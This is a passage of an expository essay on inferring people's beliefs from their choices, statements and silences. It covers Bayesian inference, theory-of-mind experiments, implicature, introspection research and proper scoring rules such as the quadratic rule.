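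In "State-Dependent Utilities" (1990), Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane showed that this problem affects the theories of Savage and of Anscombe and Aumann. An agent for whom every prize is worth four times as much in a drought can obey all of their axioms. The credences derived from their theorems will then be wrong, although they predict her choices perfectly. Savage's credences are unique only because he assumes that an outcome's utility is the same in every state. Rosa's observer could look for a prize that Rosa values equally in both kinds of summer, but would need evidence other than Rosa's bets to identify one.

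Economists face a similar problem with ordinary choices, where nobody has designed the options to separate beliefs from desires. Charles Manski argued in "Measuring Expectations" (2004) that data on choices may fit many combinations of expectations and preferences. For example, a student who leaves school at sixteen may think that more schooling would not raise her wages, or she may expect it to raise them a great deal but dislike school even more. Researchers have often dealt with this by assuming that people's expectations are accurate. If the student in fact underestimates how much schooling would raise her wages, researchers who make this assumption will overestimate how much she dislikes school.

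Manski recommended asking people directly for their expectations, as probabilities. These answers have their own problems, which researchers try to reduce by wording questions carefully and using payments that reward honest answers (*proper scoring rules*).

### The monk who wants nothing

All of these methods require an agent who prefers some things to others. In 2007, Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek imagined a Zen monk who has no preferences. He looks across a valley and is confident that the mountain on the other side is Everest and not K2, but he does not care whether he would win or lose a bet on it. They concluded that if such a monk is even conceivable, credences cannot be conceptually tied to preferences.

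Elliott thinks the difficulty remains even if every real person, including a monk, prefers some things to others. On most theories of decision, some agents who have preferences could have had those same preferences with different credences. He calls these agents "non-denominational monks". Rosa, who cares about her farm, illustrates the same difficulty.

Elliott accepts that the example of the monk refutes the view that an agent's credences are nothing more than its current preferences, but he doubts that many philosophers have held this view. Ramsey, for one, thought that beliefs cause preferences and that a belief's strength explains how much it influences them. A cause can exist without having its usual effects. Elliott therefore still ties credence to preference, but he includes the preferences an agent *would* have in other circumstances.

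He imagines two monks, Zee and Zed, who have different credences and no desires. Telling them new facts would not reveal the difference, because they would remain indifferent to everything. Their backgrounds may not reveal it either, since they could come from the same community and have seen the same evidence. Suppose Zee's credence that the mountain is Everest is 0.6 and Zed's is 0.3. If both acquired Mina's tastes and kept their credences, Zee would be indifferent between the boat trip and "the concert if it is Everest, the museum if it is not". Zed would take the boat trip, because the gamble would be worth only 3 to him.

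Elliott describes a transparent robot called Robo to show how this could fix an agent's credences in general. Robo's head has one compartment labelled "bel" and another labelled "des", and together they determine what he chooses. Engineers cannot always work out the state of "bel" from Robo's current preferences, because different combinations of states sometimes produce the same preferences. So they hold "bel" fixed, run through all the states of "des" and record Robo's preferences each time. If Robo follows something like expected utility theory, any two sets of credences should produce different records, so the engineers can identify which credences each state of "bel" stands for.

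Elliott admits that people are messier than Robo, and that no decision theory is likely to describe a human brain exactly, so an interpretation of a person could fit only approximately. His argument is about what credences are, and he explicitly leaves aside how to measure them by observing choices. A visitor to the monastery cannot give Zee new desires and leave everything else alone, but most agents' desires change on their own. If Joe walks past the fridge all afternoon but heads straight for it when he gets thirsty, his housemate can infer that he expects to find a drink there.

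### Inferring beliefs by Bayes' rule

Joe's housemate can only observe what Joe happens to do. An observer in this position usually cannot prove that an agent has a certain belief, but she can use *Bayes' rule* to work out how probable it is. For each possible explanation, she multiplies its *prior*, the probability she gave it beforehand, by the probability of the observed action if that explanation were true. She then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

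Suppose an observer sees a neighbour leave home with an umbrella. The neighbour may or may not expect rain, and may or may not mind getting wet. The observer begins by giving each of these four combinations a probability of 0.25. The observer thinks the neighbour would take the umbrella with probability 0.9 if she expected rain and minded getting wet, 0.2 if she expected rain and did not mind, and 0.1 otherwise, perhaps out of habit.

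| Neighbour's state of mind | Prior | Probability of taking the umbrella | Probability after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expects rain, minds getting wet | 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Expects rain, does not mind | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.15 |
| Does not expect rain, minds getting wet | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Does not expect rain, does not mind | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.08 |

Adding the top two rows (before rounding) gives a probability of 0.85 that the neighbour expects rain. Seeing the umbrella also raises the probability that she minds getting wet from 0.5 to 0.77, because the explanation that best fits the umbrella is that she expects rain and minds getting wet.

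If the observer knew that the neighbour does not mind getting wet, only the second and fourth rows would remain, and the probability that she expects rain would be 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.1), or 0.67. If the observer knew that she does mind, the probability would be 0.9. So how much an action reveals about a belief depends on what the observer knows about the agent's desires.

A *likelihood ratio* expresses this as one number, which is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is if a hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the neighbour minds getting wet, the umbrella is 9 times as probable when she expects rain as when she doesn't, but if she doesn't mind, it is only twice as probable. If the observer has no idea whether she minds, the ratio is 5.5.

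The prior matters too. In a dry month, the observer might start with a probability of only 0.1 that the neighbour expects rain. With the same ratio of 5.5, seeing the umbrella would raise this to 0.38, so the observer should still think it more likely that the neighbour is carrying it for some other reason.

### The food-truck experiments

In the umbrella example, the observer made up the probability of each action. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) presents a computer model that calculates such probabilities by assuming that agents are roughly rational, and tests whether people's judgements follow the same pattern.

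Participants watched animations of a hungry student, shown as a triangle, looking for lunch on a campus. Three food trucks serve the campus, one Korean, one Lebanese and one Mexican, but there are only two parking spots. In one animation, the student can see from his office that the Korean truck is in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck there, and goes back to the Korean truck. Participants inferred that he liked Mexican food best and had probably expected the Mexican truck to be in the far spot, though no Mexican truck appeared.

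To reach such conclusions, the model considers many combinations of desires and starting beliefs. For each one:

1. It works out what the student can see from each position, treating anything in his line of sight as something he notices.
2. It updates his beliefs in the light of what he sees, so he stops expecting the Mexican truck once he has looked around the corner.
3. It calculates how good each possible move would be for him, given those beliefs and desires and a small cost for every step.
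4. It gives each move a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), so better moves are more likely but mistakes can happen. β controls how reliably he picks the best move. At 2.5, the value that best fitted people's judgements in the first experiment, a move one unit better than another is about 12 times as likely.

The model then applies Bayes' rule to the whole walk. If the student turns back after seeing the Lebanese truck, combinations in which he likes Lebanese food best become very improbable.

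In the first experiment, 16 people each rated the student's desires and his original beliefs about the far spot. Baker and colleagues compared the average ratings with the model's estimates in 73 scenarios. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs, where 1 would mean that ratings and estimates rose and fell together perfectly.

In the second experiment, participants knew what the student liked but could not see where three food carts were, and had to work it out from his walk. He preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. In one scenario, he saw the cart in the north spot, walked on to the west spot and then returned to the north. Participants mostly concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west, which makes sense if he found the Afghan cart closed and went back to his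 second choice. Across 19 scenarios, the correlation between the model and the average judgement was 0.91.

The researchers also tested three simpler models. One assumed that the student always knew where the trucks were, and another assumed that walking took him no effort. The third ignored his state of mind and predicted people's ratings from cues in his movement, such as whether he moved towards a truck.

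| Model | Desires (experiment 1) | Beliefs (experiment 1) | Cart locations (experiment 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Movement cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The model that ignores the effort of walking fails because, if walking took no effort, the student might as well check the far spot even if he thought the Mexican truck was very unlikely to be there. His detour is evidence of what he expected to find because it takes effort.

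In the first experiment, the cue model predicted people's belief ratings almost as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone do not show that people reason about a mind. However, the cue model's predictions fell mostly into two clusters, while people's ratings varied more, and the researchers had to fit it separately to each experiment. The better evidence for the full model is that it also predicted the desires and the cart locations.

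These correlations measure how well the model matches human observers, not how often the observers are right, because the triangle had no actual beliefs. Baker and colleagues excluded five other scenarios from their analysis because the student's path did not fit the assumption that he was rational.

### From actions to statements about belief

People usually describe beliefs in words rather than ratings. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to sentences such as "The player believes that box 3 is empty". It used an animated maze game in which a player has to reach one of four gems, some behind locked doors. The keys may be hidden in two or three boxes. The observer can't see inside the boxes and doesn't know which gem the player wants.

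One group of participants watched the player and wrote sentences about its beliefs. Two other groups, of 94 and 104 people, rated how likely some of these sentences were to be true at different points in the game. The study's model used a small language model to translate each sentence into a formula about the player's credences. It then inferred the credences from the player's moves, much as the food-truck model does.

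The translation gives each expression a minimum credence. The thresholds that best fitted people's ratings were 0.2 for "might", 0.7 for "likely", 0.75 for "believes" and 0.95 for "must". These numbers suit a maze with a few boxes, but they do not define belief, as the lottery example shows.

In one maze, the player began by walking away from box 3, and participants rated "The player believes that box 3 is empty" as more likely than not. The player then found box 2 empty and turned back towards box 3. Ratings of that statement fell, since a player has little reason to go to a box it thinks is empty. Ratings of "The player initially believed that box 3 was empty" fell less sharply. An observer can tell from the early moves that the player thought the key was more likely to be in box 2, but not whether it was sure that box 3 was empty.

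Across 20 mazes, the correlation between the model's answers and the average human ratings was 0.76. It was only 0.10 for a version in which the player always knew where the keys were. For a version in which the player moved towards its goal without planning to fetch keys first, the correlation was 0.40 overall and only 0.07 for sentences about what the player had believed at the start. A detour to a box that is not on the way to any gem is evidence that the player hoped to find a key there, but only if the player can plan ahead.

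Ying and colleagues also gave the task to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with pictures and written accounts of the player's moves. Its best correlation with human ratings was 0.52, and it often gave high ratings to sentences that people thought unlikely. Models have improved a lot since then, so this result is mainly useful for comparing GPT-4o with other methods of its time.

### When the agent may be irrational

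Each of these inferences assumes that the agent mostly does what is best by its own lights. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without that assumption. They described an agent in terms of:

- its *policy*, which is what it would do in every situation
- its *reward function*, which is how much it values each action in each situation
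- its *planner*, which turns the reward function into a policy and includes all of its reasoning, biases and mistakes.

They showed that even an observer who knows the whole policy, which is more than anyone could learn by watching, cannot rule out any reward function. For every reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy. If nothing limits how irrational Karl might be, his habit of carrying an umbrella on cloudy days is compatible with his wanting to stay dry, wanting to get soaked or caring only about chess.

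Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out every absurd explanation of an agent's behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann found that some are among the simplest, when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. Karl might value nothing and follow his policy regardless, he might value doing exactly what he does for its own sake, or he might hate doing exactly what he does and always choose the worst option available.

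The absurd explanations can't be much longer than the shortest explanation of Karl, because any full explanation already contains the information needed to work out his policy, and a few more lines of code turn that policy into an absurd explanation. A sensible explanation also has an opposite that is about equally simple. Karl would behave the same way if he wanted to stay dry and usually chose well, or if he wanted to get wet and usually chose badly.

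The same reversal can affect beliefs. In Lewis's terms, taking his umbrella was Karl's better option if his credence in rain was above 0.2. If he always chose the worse option, he would take it when his credence was below 0.2. An observer who did not know whether Karl chose better or worse options could not tell from the umbrella whether his credence was above or below 0.2.

The result depends on the programming language used to measure simplicity, and Armstrong and Mindermann had to assume a "reasonable" one in which the conversions are short. They proved that the absurd explanations are close to the simplest possible, but only argued that the sensible one is more complex. Their main reason is that human biases are detailed and irregular. In one well-known experiment, people changed how much they would pay for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers. A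 full account of a person would have to include how strong this effect is for chocolate and for wine.

People nevertheless judge one another's goals and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann concluded that they must share assumptions about what people tend to want and what counts as reasonable, which they did not learn from observation alone. They called these *normative assumptions*. An observer could choose among several:

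- **The agent is roughly rational and makes random mistakes.** The food-truck model assumes this. It works badly if the agent keeps making the same mistake, because the observer will take the mistake for a preference.
- **The agent has particular biases.** Researchers have built models that allow for impatience or short-sighted planning, for example, and that estimate these along with the agent's preferences. They still have to decide in advance which biases to include.
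- **The agent reasons in a similar way when its goal is known.** The observer can study its mistakes on tasks where she knows what it is trying to do, then allow for similar mistakes elsewhere.
- **The agent's beliefs reflect what it has seen.** This is close to Lewis's principle of charity. Without it, someone watching people go over Niagara Falls might conclude that they wanted to die, instead of asking what they had heard about deep water.

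Another option is to learn from agents whose beliefs are known. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) simulated pedestrians that walk to 24 places, such as restaurants, and sometimes wrongly believe that a place is closed. They trained a neural network to infer these beliefs by comparing a pedestrian's long-term habits with its recent walks. A pedestrian that has stopped going to a place it used to visit often may think the place has closed.

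The agent may also have lost interest, and the walks alone do not always show which explanation is right. Doering and colleagues could train and check the network only because they had set the pedestrians' beliefs and preferences themselves. They do not claim that these can be recovered from behaviour alone, and they note that records of real people's movements do not include labels for beliefs or preferences.

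## Reading statements and silences

A real pedestrian, unlike a simulated one, can say why she no longer goes to a café. Her answer may settle questions that we can't answer by watching where she walks. It can also mislead, because she may be lying, guessing or saying what she thinks her listener wants to hear.

### Sincerity and Moore's paradox

In the 1940s the philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to sentences such as "It is raining but I do not believe that it is raining". Such a sentence could easily be true, since it often rains without a particular person believing it, yet it sounds absurd to assert. Philosophers call this *Moore's paradox*.

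"It is raining but I do not believe it" sounds absurd, but "It is raining but Karl does not believe it" and "It was raining but I did not believe it" are ordinary remarks. According to a common explanation, a speaker who asserts that it is raining presents herself as believing it, although she states only something about the weather. If she adds that she does not believe it, she takes back what she has just conveyed about herself. Nobody could coherently believe the whole absurd sentence either, because believing its first half would make its second half false.

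The paradox supports the idea that assertions express beliefs, but a speaker can express a belief she does not have, as a liar does. How much an observer can infer from an assertion depends on how much more probable it is from a believer than from a non-believer. Suppose a neighbour would mention that the bins go out on Tuesday with probability 0.5 if she believed it and 0.005 if she did not. The likelihood ratio is 100, so her remark raises an even prior to 0.99. A salesman might say "This is the last one in stock" with probability 0.9 if he believed it and 0.6 if he did not. The likelihood ratio is then only 1.5, which raises an even prior to 0.6.

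Speakers who are not lying may also assert things for reasons other than reporting a belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* lists coordinating actions and defending arguments among the purposes of assertion, along with communicating beliefs. Researchers commonly assert their own cutting-edge theories despite good reasons to be sceptical of such theories. In *Endorsement and Assertion*, Fleisher explains this by *endorsement*, an attitude of committed advocacy that is separate from belief. If he is right, a physicist who tells a seminar that her new theory is true may be sincere in the way the seminar expects without believing the theory. Survey respondents can also be insincere, and better questions can partly remove their reasons for it.

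### How confident an asserter has to be

Tom thinks his colleague Anita has a 0.6 chance of getting a job. When someone asks him who will get it, he answers, "Anita will." Philosophers disagree about whether Tom believes what he said and whether he should have said it.

Timothy Williamson defended the influential view that people should assert only what they know. Tom doesn't know that Anita will get the job, so on this view he shouldn't have said that she will. In *Belief is weak*, Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016) agree that asserting something requires near-complete confidence, but argue that believing it requires only thinking it likely. If they are right, Tom believes that Anita will get the job but still isn't entitled to say so.

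Part of their case comes from how people use the word "believe". "I believe it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds normal, while "It's raining, but I'm not sure that it is" sounds almost as odd as Moore's sentence. They also point to negation, since someone who says "I don't believe it will rain" usually means that she believes it will stay dry. "Likely" works in the same way, but a strong word such as "certain" does not, because a person who is not certain of rain need not be certain of a dry day. Clarke, in *Strong Belief is Ordinary*, replies that other everyday expressions for belief fail these tests. For example, "I'm convinced that it's raining, but I'm not sure" sounds wrong. The tests may therefore reveal more about one verb than about the ordinary concept of belief. *A Puzzle About Weak Belief* argues that defenders of weak belief also struggle to account for beliefs about what will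 happen *if* something else does.

Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, accept that belief is weak and argue that assertion is just as weak. On their account the basic rule is to say what you believe, so Tom did nothing wrong. They suggest that both believing and asserting involve a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. Tom could have answered "One of the applicants will", which is safer but useless to anyone who wants to know which.

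Philosophers have not settled what people should assert, and even a correct rule would not show that people follow it. An observer should therefore treat Tom's flat "Anita will" as compatible with a fairly wide range of credences. She can narrow the range by asking him whether he is sure. If he retreats to "Well, I think so", his credence was probably nearer 0.6 than 1. It also helps to know what would happen to him if he were wrong, since people tend to choose their words more carefully when somebody is about to rely on what they say.

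### What a statement reveals without stating it

Suppose a wedding guest called Hana says, "Some of Ben's sisters came to the wedding." She states only that at least some of them came, but a listener can infer that she thinks Ben has sisters, and probably that she thinks at least one of them stayed away. The listener makes these two inferences in different ways.

Normally, a speaker who uses the sentence takes for granted that Ben has sisters. An assumption like this is called a *presupposition*, and it usually remains when the speaker turns the statement into a question or puts it after "if". Someone who asks "Did some of Ben's sisters come to the wedding?" does not state that anyone came, but still seems to think that Ben has sisters.

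According to the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, speakers presuppose whatever they treat as *common ground*, the information that everyone in a conversation accepts for its purposes and takes the others to accept. Speakers do not always have to establish this information first. If Hana says that she must collect her brother from the station, listeners who did not know she had a brother will usually add that fact to the common ground.

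People can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it. A father who asks his daughter what time Father Christmas is coming presupposes that Father Christmas exists, but he doesn't believe it. Presuppositions are still useful to an observer because speakers often pay less attention to them than to their main point. For example, a suspect who asks "Where did they find the second knife?" has revealed that he thinks there were two knives.

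That at least one sister stayed away is an *implicature*, a term that the philosopher H. P. Grice introduced for what a speaker conveys without saying it. Grice argued that people in conversation expect one another to cooperate, which includes giving as much information as the conversation needs, having evidence for what they say and keeping to what is relevant. Hana's listener can reason as follows:

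1. Hana said that some of the sisters came. "All of Ben's sisters came" would have been more informative, just as relevant and no harder to say.
2. If she believed that they all came, she would probably have said so.
3. So she does not believe that they all came.
4. She was at the wedding and knows the family, so she probably has a view about whether they all came.
5. So she believes that they did not all come.

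The listener needs step 4 to avoid attributing to Hana a belief she may not have. If she had left after ten minutes, she might not know how many sisters arrived later, and the listener could conclude only that she lacks the belief that they all came. It is easy to confuse lacking that belief with believing that they didn't all come.

Implicatures can also depend on relevance. In one of Grice's examples, a man standing by a car says he is out of petrol, and a passer-by tells him there is a garage round the corner. The remark would be pointless if the passer-by thought the garage was shut, so she presumably thinks it is open, or at least may be.

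A speaker can *cancel* an implicature without contradicting herself by adding something that rules it out. Hana can say, "Some of Ben's sisters came to the wedding. In fact, they all did." The listener should then drop the inference that Hana believes some stayed away, and conclude that she believes they all came. The presupposition that Ben has sisters is harder to cancel. If Hana says, "Some of Ben's sisters came to the wedding. In fact, he has no sisters," the listener is left wondering what she meant. Cancelling is easier when the sentence is negative. "Ben's sisters didn't come to the wedding, because he hasn't got any" is an acceptable way to correct someone who thought he had sisters.

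| | Ben has sisters | Not all of them came |
|---|---|---|
| Type of inference | Presupposition | Implicature |
| "Did some of Ben's sisters come?" | Still conveys it | Does not convey it |
| Can Hana withdraw it straight after her original statement? | Not without contradicting herself | Yes |
| What the listener has to assume | Hana is not just playing along with a shared pretence | Hana is cooperating and knows who came |

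Inferring "not all" from "some" assumes that the speaker is being cooperative, and this assumption often fails. A witness under hostile questioning or someone selling a used car may say "some" while believing "all", hoping that the listener draws the wrong conclusion.

### What silence shows

Hana's listener relied on something she did not say. Observers also draw conclusions when a person says nothing at all, which raises the same question of what that person would have said if she had held the belief.

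Suppose Priya is having dinner with her new manager, and another guest wonders whether she thinks the fish has gone off. He begins with a probability of 0.5. Priya is polite, so even if she thought the fish was off, she would say so with a probability of only 0.3. If she did not think so, she might still say it as a joke, with probability 0.02. She says nothing. A believer would stay silent with probability 0.7 and a non-believer with probability 0.98, so by Bayes' rule the probability that she thinks the fish is off is:

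(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.98) = 0.42

Her silence barely changes the probability that she thinks the fish is bad. Now suppose she is eating at home with her brother, whom she would tell about bad fish with probability 0.95. If she thought the fish was bad, she would stay silent with probability only 0.05. The same calculation now gives a 0.05 probability that she thinks the fish is bad, so her brother can be fairly sure she thinks it is fine.

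How strongly silence counts against a belief therefore depends on how much less often believers would stay silent than non-believers. A Muscovite who disapproved of Stalin's purges would have kept quiet, but so would a neighbour who approved of them and thought politics a dangerous subject, so an observer would have learned little from either man's silence.

Speaking up can reveal far more than silence in the same situation. If Priya does tell her manager that the fish is off, the likelihood ratio is 0.3 / 0.02, or 15, and the guest's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.94.

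Repeated silences can be stronger evidence than a single one. Suppose a colleague who thought the firm was failing would mention it at any one lunch with probability 0.3, and a colleague who did not think so would mention it with probability 0.02. Ten lunches without her mentioning it would lower the probability that she thinks the firm is failing from 0.5 to 0.03. This calculation assumes that each lunch is an independent chance for her to speak. If she decided at the start to keep the matter to herself, the next nine silences add no evidence beyond the first.

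### What silence entitles a listener to assume

People often take silence as a sign of agreement, and Sanford Goldberg has argued that they are normally entitled to. Lackey's *Silence and Objecting* (2018) quotes his principle that competent speakers are entitled by default to assume that a listener's silence indicates acceptance. Goldberg's *Conversational Pressure* (2020) defends a version that Klieber's *Conversational silence, reconsidered* (2024) calls "No Silent Rejection". It says that a listener who stays silent has not rejected what the speaker said, unless certain conditions defeat that assumption. Both versions allow for exceptions, such as a listener who did not hear or who is under threat.

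Critics think that the exceptions are too common for acceptance to be the default. Lackey argues that Goldberg's account is wrong because it does not reflect actual conditions, in which some people can object far more safely than others. Tanesini, in *Eloquent Silences*, points out that people also use silence to communicate, and usually not to express acceptance. She describes a political dissident who says nothing when her interrogators repeatedly ask for the names of other activists, and nobody in the room takes her silence for agreement.

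Goldberg agrees that silence under oppression typically reflects many things other than acceptance. In *Silence Misinterpreted* he argues that this is a reason to keep the entitlement to treat silence as acceptance. A powerful speaker who wrongly assumes the entitlement applies will mistake a silence he enforced for agreement. Goldberg thinks this helps explain why such silencing is so widespread and what is wrong with it. He also thinks the entitlement is part of the remedy.

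This argument is largely about what listeners may fairly assume, and so who is to blame when they are wrong. An observer who wants to know what someone believes can instead use what she knows about that person. Suppose a manager tells a meeting that the reorganisation is working. The probability of objecting is 0.8 for a senior partner who disagrees, 0.1 for a trainee who disagrees, and 0.02 for anyone who agrees. With an even prior, silence raises the probability of agreement to 0.83 for the partner but only to 0.52 for the trainee. An observer who can tell the two apart therefore has little use for a default that covers both. Courts draw a similar distinction when they decide whether silence after an accusation counts as an admission.

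### Asking people why they chose

An observer can often end a silence by asking a question, but the answer will be reliable only if the other person is honest and knows what they believe. Psychologists have long disagreed about how well people know their own minds.

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), an influential review, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. In their best-known study, Nisbett and Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position might have affected their choice, virtually all denied it, many with a worried look.

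Nisbett and Wilson found similar mistakes when they had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them to name, for example, a detergent. Learning the pairs raised the frequency of the expected answers, such as Tide, from 10% to 20%. Students almost never mentioned the pairs when explaining their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it. When asked directly whether the pairs had affected their answers, about a third said they probably had, but these students were not reliably the ones whom the pairs had influenced.

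People also reported influences that did not exist. Another group watched a documentary while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one rating. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices with general theories about what is likely to cause what. A noisy saw seems like a plausible reason to enjoy a film less, while few would think of a stocking's position on a table as a reason to prefer it. In line with this, people who only read about an experiment predicted much the same influences as the participants reported.

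Most of these mistakes are about the causes of a judgement. A shopper who says she chose the right-hand pair for its quality may be wrong about why she chose it, but she probably believes it is the best pair. Other work in the review casts doubt on people's reports of the beliefs themselves. In a 1970 experiment by Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell, students wrote essays against their own opinions. Those who thought they had written by choice shifted towards the view in the essay. When the researchers asked what they had thought a week earlier, these students gave their new opinion. An observer should therefore be wary of what people say they used to believe.

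### Objections to the stockings study

Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their studies. They had chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their predictions about what would influence people proved no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. They also accepted that people might give more accurate reports if researchers interrupted them during a decision or trained them to pay attention to how they decide.

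Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, argue that the shoppers may have been right about why they chose as they did. Suppose a shopper looks at the stockings from left to right and follows the rule "prefer this pair if it is no worse than the last one". If the pairs are identical, she will choose the one on the far right. She is comparing quality, as she says, and position matters only because it sets the order in which she looks. Newell and Shanks compare her to someone who views a flat each day from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be strange to conclude that this person unconsciously prefers Thursdays. To show that the shoppers were unaware of how they decided, the researchers would have had to ask them whether they had compared the pairs one after another.

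*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes a related objection. It argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and then blame introspection for failing to detect those causes.

### Choice blindness

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, tested people's explanations of individual choices. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed the participant the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In three trials, he used a card trick to hand over the photograph of the other woman instead.

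Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Counting everything they said afterwards, they detected no more than 26%. They missed swaps between very different faces about as often as swaps between similar ones. Some gave reasons that could not have been behind the original choice, such as praising the woman's dark hair after choosing a blonde. Independent raters found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as those for choices people had really made. Johansson and colleagues called the effect *choice blindness*. According to *People confabulate with high confidence*, researchers have since extended it to economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgements.

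Counting detections in this way assumes that people who noticed a swap would have said so. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, using a computer version in which 41 participants chose between colour photographs. The researchers swapped eight choices, measured the participants' pupils and later asked them to pick out the swaps. Participants mentioned 56% of the swaps at the time and later identified 83% of the ones they had not mentioned. Their pupils widened at both reported and unreported swaps. Of the ten people who never mentioned a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment.

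This suggests that participants who noticed a swap mentioned it only about six times in ten, so silence was weak evidence of not noticing. But when Grassi and colleagues repeated the experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had not mentioned, though their pupils again widened. Participants in both experiments also had five seconds to look at each picture before explaining their choice, and saw no card trick to persuade them that a swap was impossible. The original result may therefore exaggerate choice blindness without being entirely wrong.

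Attention at the time of choosing seems to matter too. In *A first person access*, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment, but for some choices an expert interviewer first helped the participant describe in detail how they had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps.

### What people report accurately

The best recent evidence that people can explain their choices comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, a 2025 paper by Morris, Carlson and colleagues. In the main task, each participant made 100 choices between two imaginary homes to rent. A table described each home by nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers separately estimated the weights that best explained each participant's choices and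 compared them with the reported weights.

In two versions of the task, the average correlation between a participant's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86. About half of the participants had an easy job because they had relied on a single feature. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. In a third version, participants chose between real films and had to watch the trailer of one they had chosen, and the correlation was 0.57. The 147 decision scientists who read about the homes task had predicted an average of 0.44.

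People were less accurate at reporting how they had combined the features, such as whether they had weighed them all or counted how many favoured each home. Between 35% and 47% identified their whole method correctly, compared with the 17% the researchers expected from guessing.

Participants could have worked out their weights by remembering their choices and reasoning as an outsider would. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer and paid the observer to infer the weights accurately. The observers' correlations averaged about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, well below the participants' own. The participants evidently knew something their choices did not show. Morris and colleagues think this knowledge probably came from introspection, though they can't rule out that participants relied on other knowledge about themselves, such as how they had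 chosen homes in the past.

These results do not directly contradict the stockings study. Participants saw the features in a table, and the researchers had told them at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. They did not have to detect an influence as unexpected as the order of the options. An observer therefore has more reason to trust a tenant who says she cared most about kitchen size than one who denies that the order of the viewings affected her choice.

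Individual accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and Morris and colleagues found no trait that reliably predicted it. People who rated themselves as reflective and insightful were no more accurate than anyone else, so an observer cannot identify reliable reporters by asking people how well they know themselves.

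## Designing questions that draw out true beliefs

An observer can ask better questions even without knowing which people understand their own beliefs. An *elicited belief* is the belief or probability that someone reports when asked. Most surveys have no consequences for careless or untruthful answers, so researchers have looked for ways to reward honest answers.

### The quadratic scoring rule

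Suppose Mina's credence that it will rain tomorrow is 0.7, and a researcher wants to learn it. The researcher could count rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and fine Mina the distance between her report and the result. But this encourages her to exaggerate. If she reports 0.7, she expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, or 0.42. If she reports 1, she loses nothing when it rains and 1 when it doesn't, so she expects to lose only 0.30.

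The *quadratic scoring rule*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, fines her the square of the distance instead.

| Mina's report | Penalty if it rains | Penalty if it does not | Expected penalty at a credence of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

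Mina now does best by telling the truth, and the same holds for any credence. If her credence is *p* and she reports *r*, her expected penalty is:

*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²

Her report does not affect the first term on the right, and the second term is zero only when *r* equals *p*. A scoring rule is *proper* if an agent expects to do best by reporting its true credence. The quadratic rule is proper, but the rule based on plain distance is not.

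A weakness of the formula is that it barely penalizes small misreports. Because the error is squared, a report that differs from Mina's belief by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to her expected penalty. If the researcher multiplies the penalties by £10, Mina loses 10p on average by saying 0.6. She might accept that loss to give a rounder number or sound cautious.

### What the rule assumes about risk

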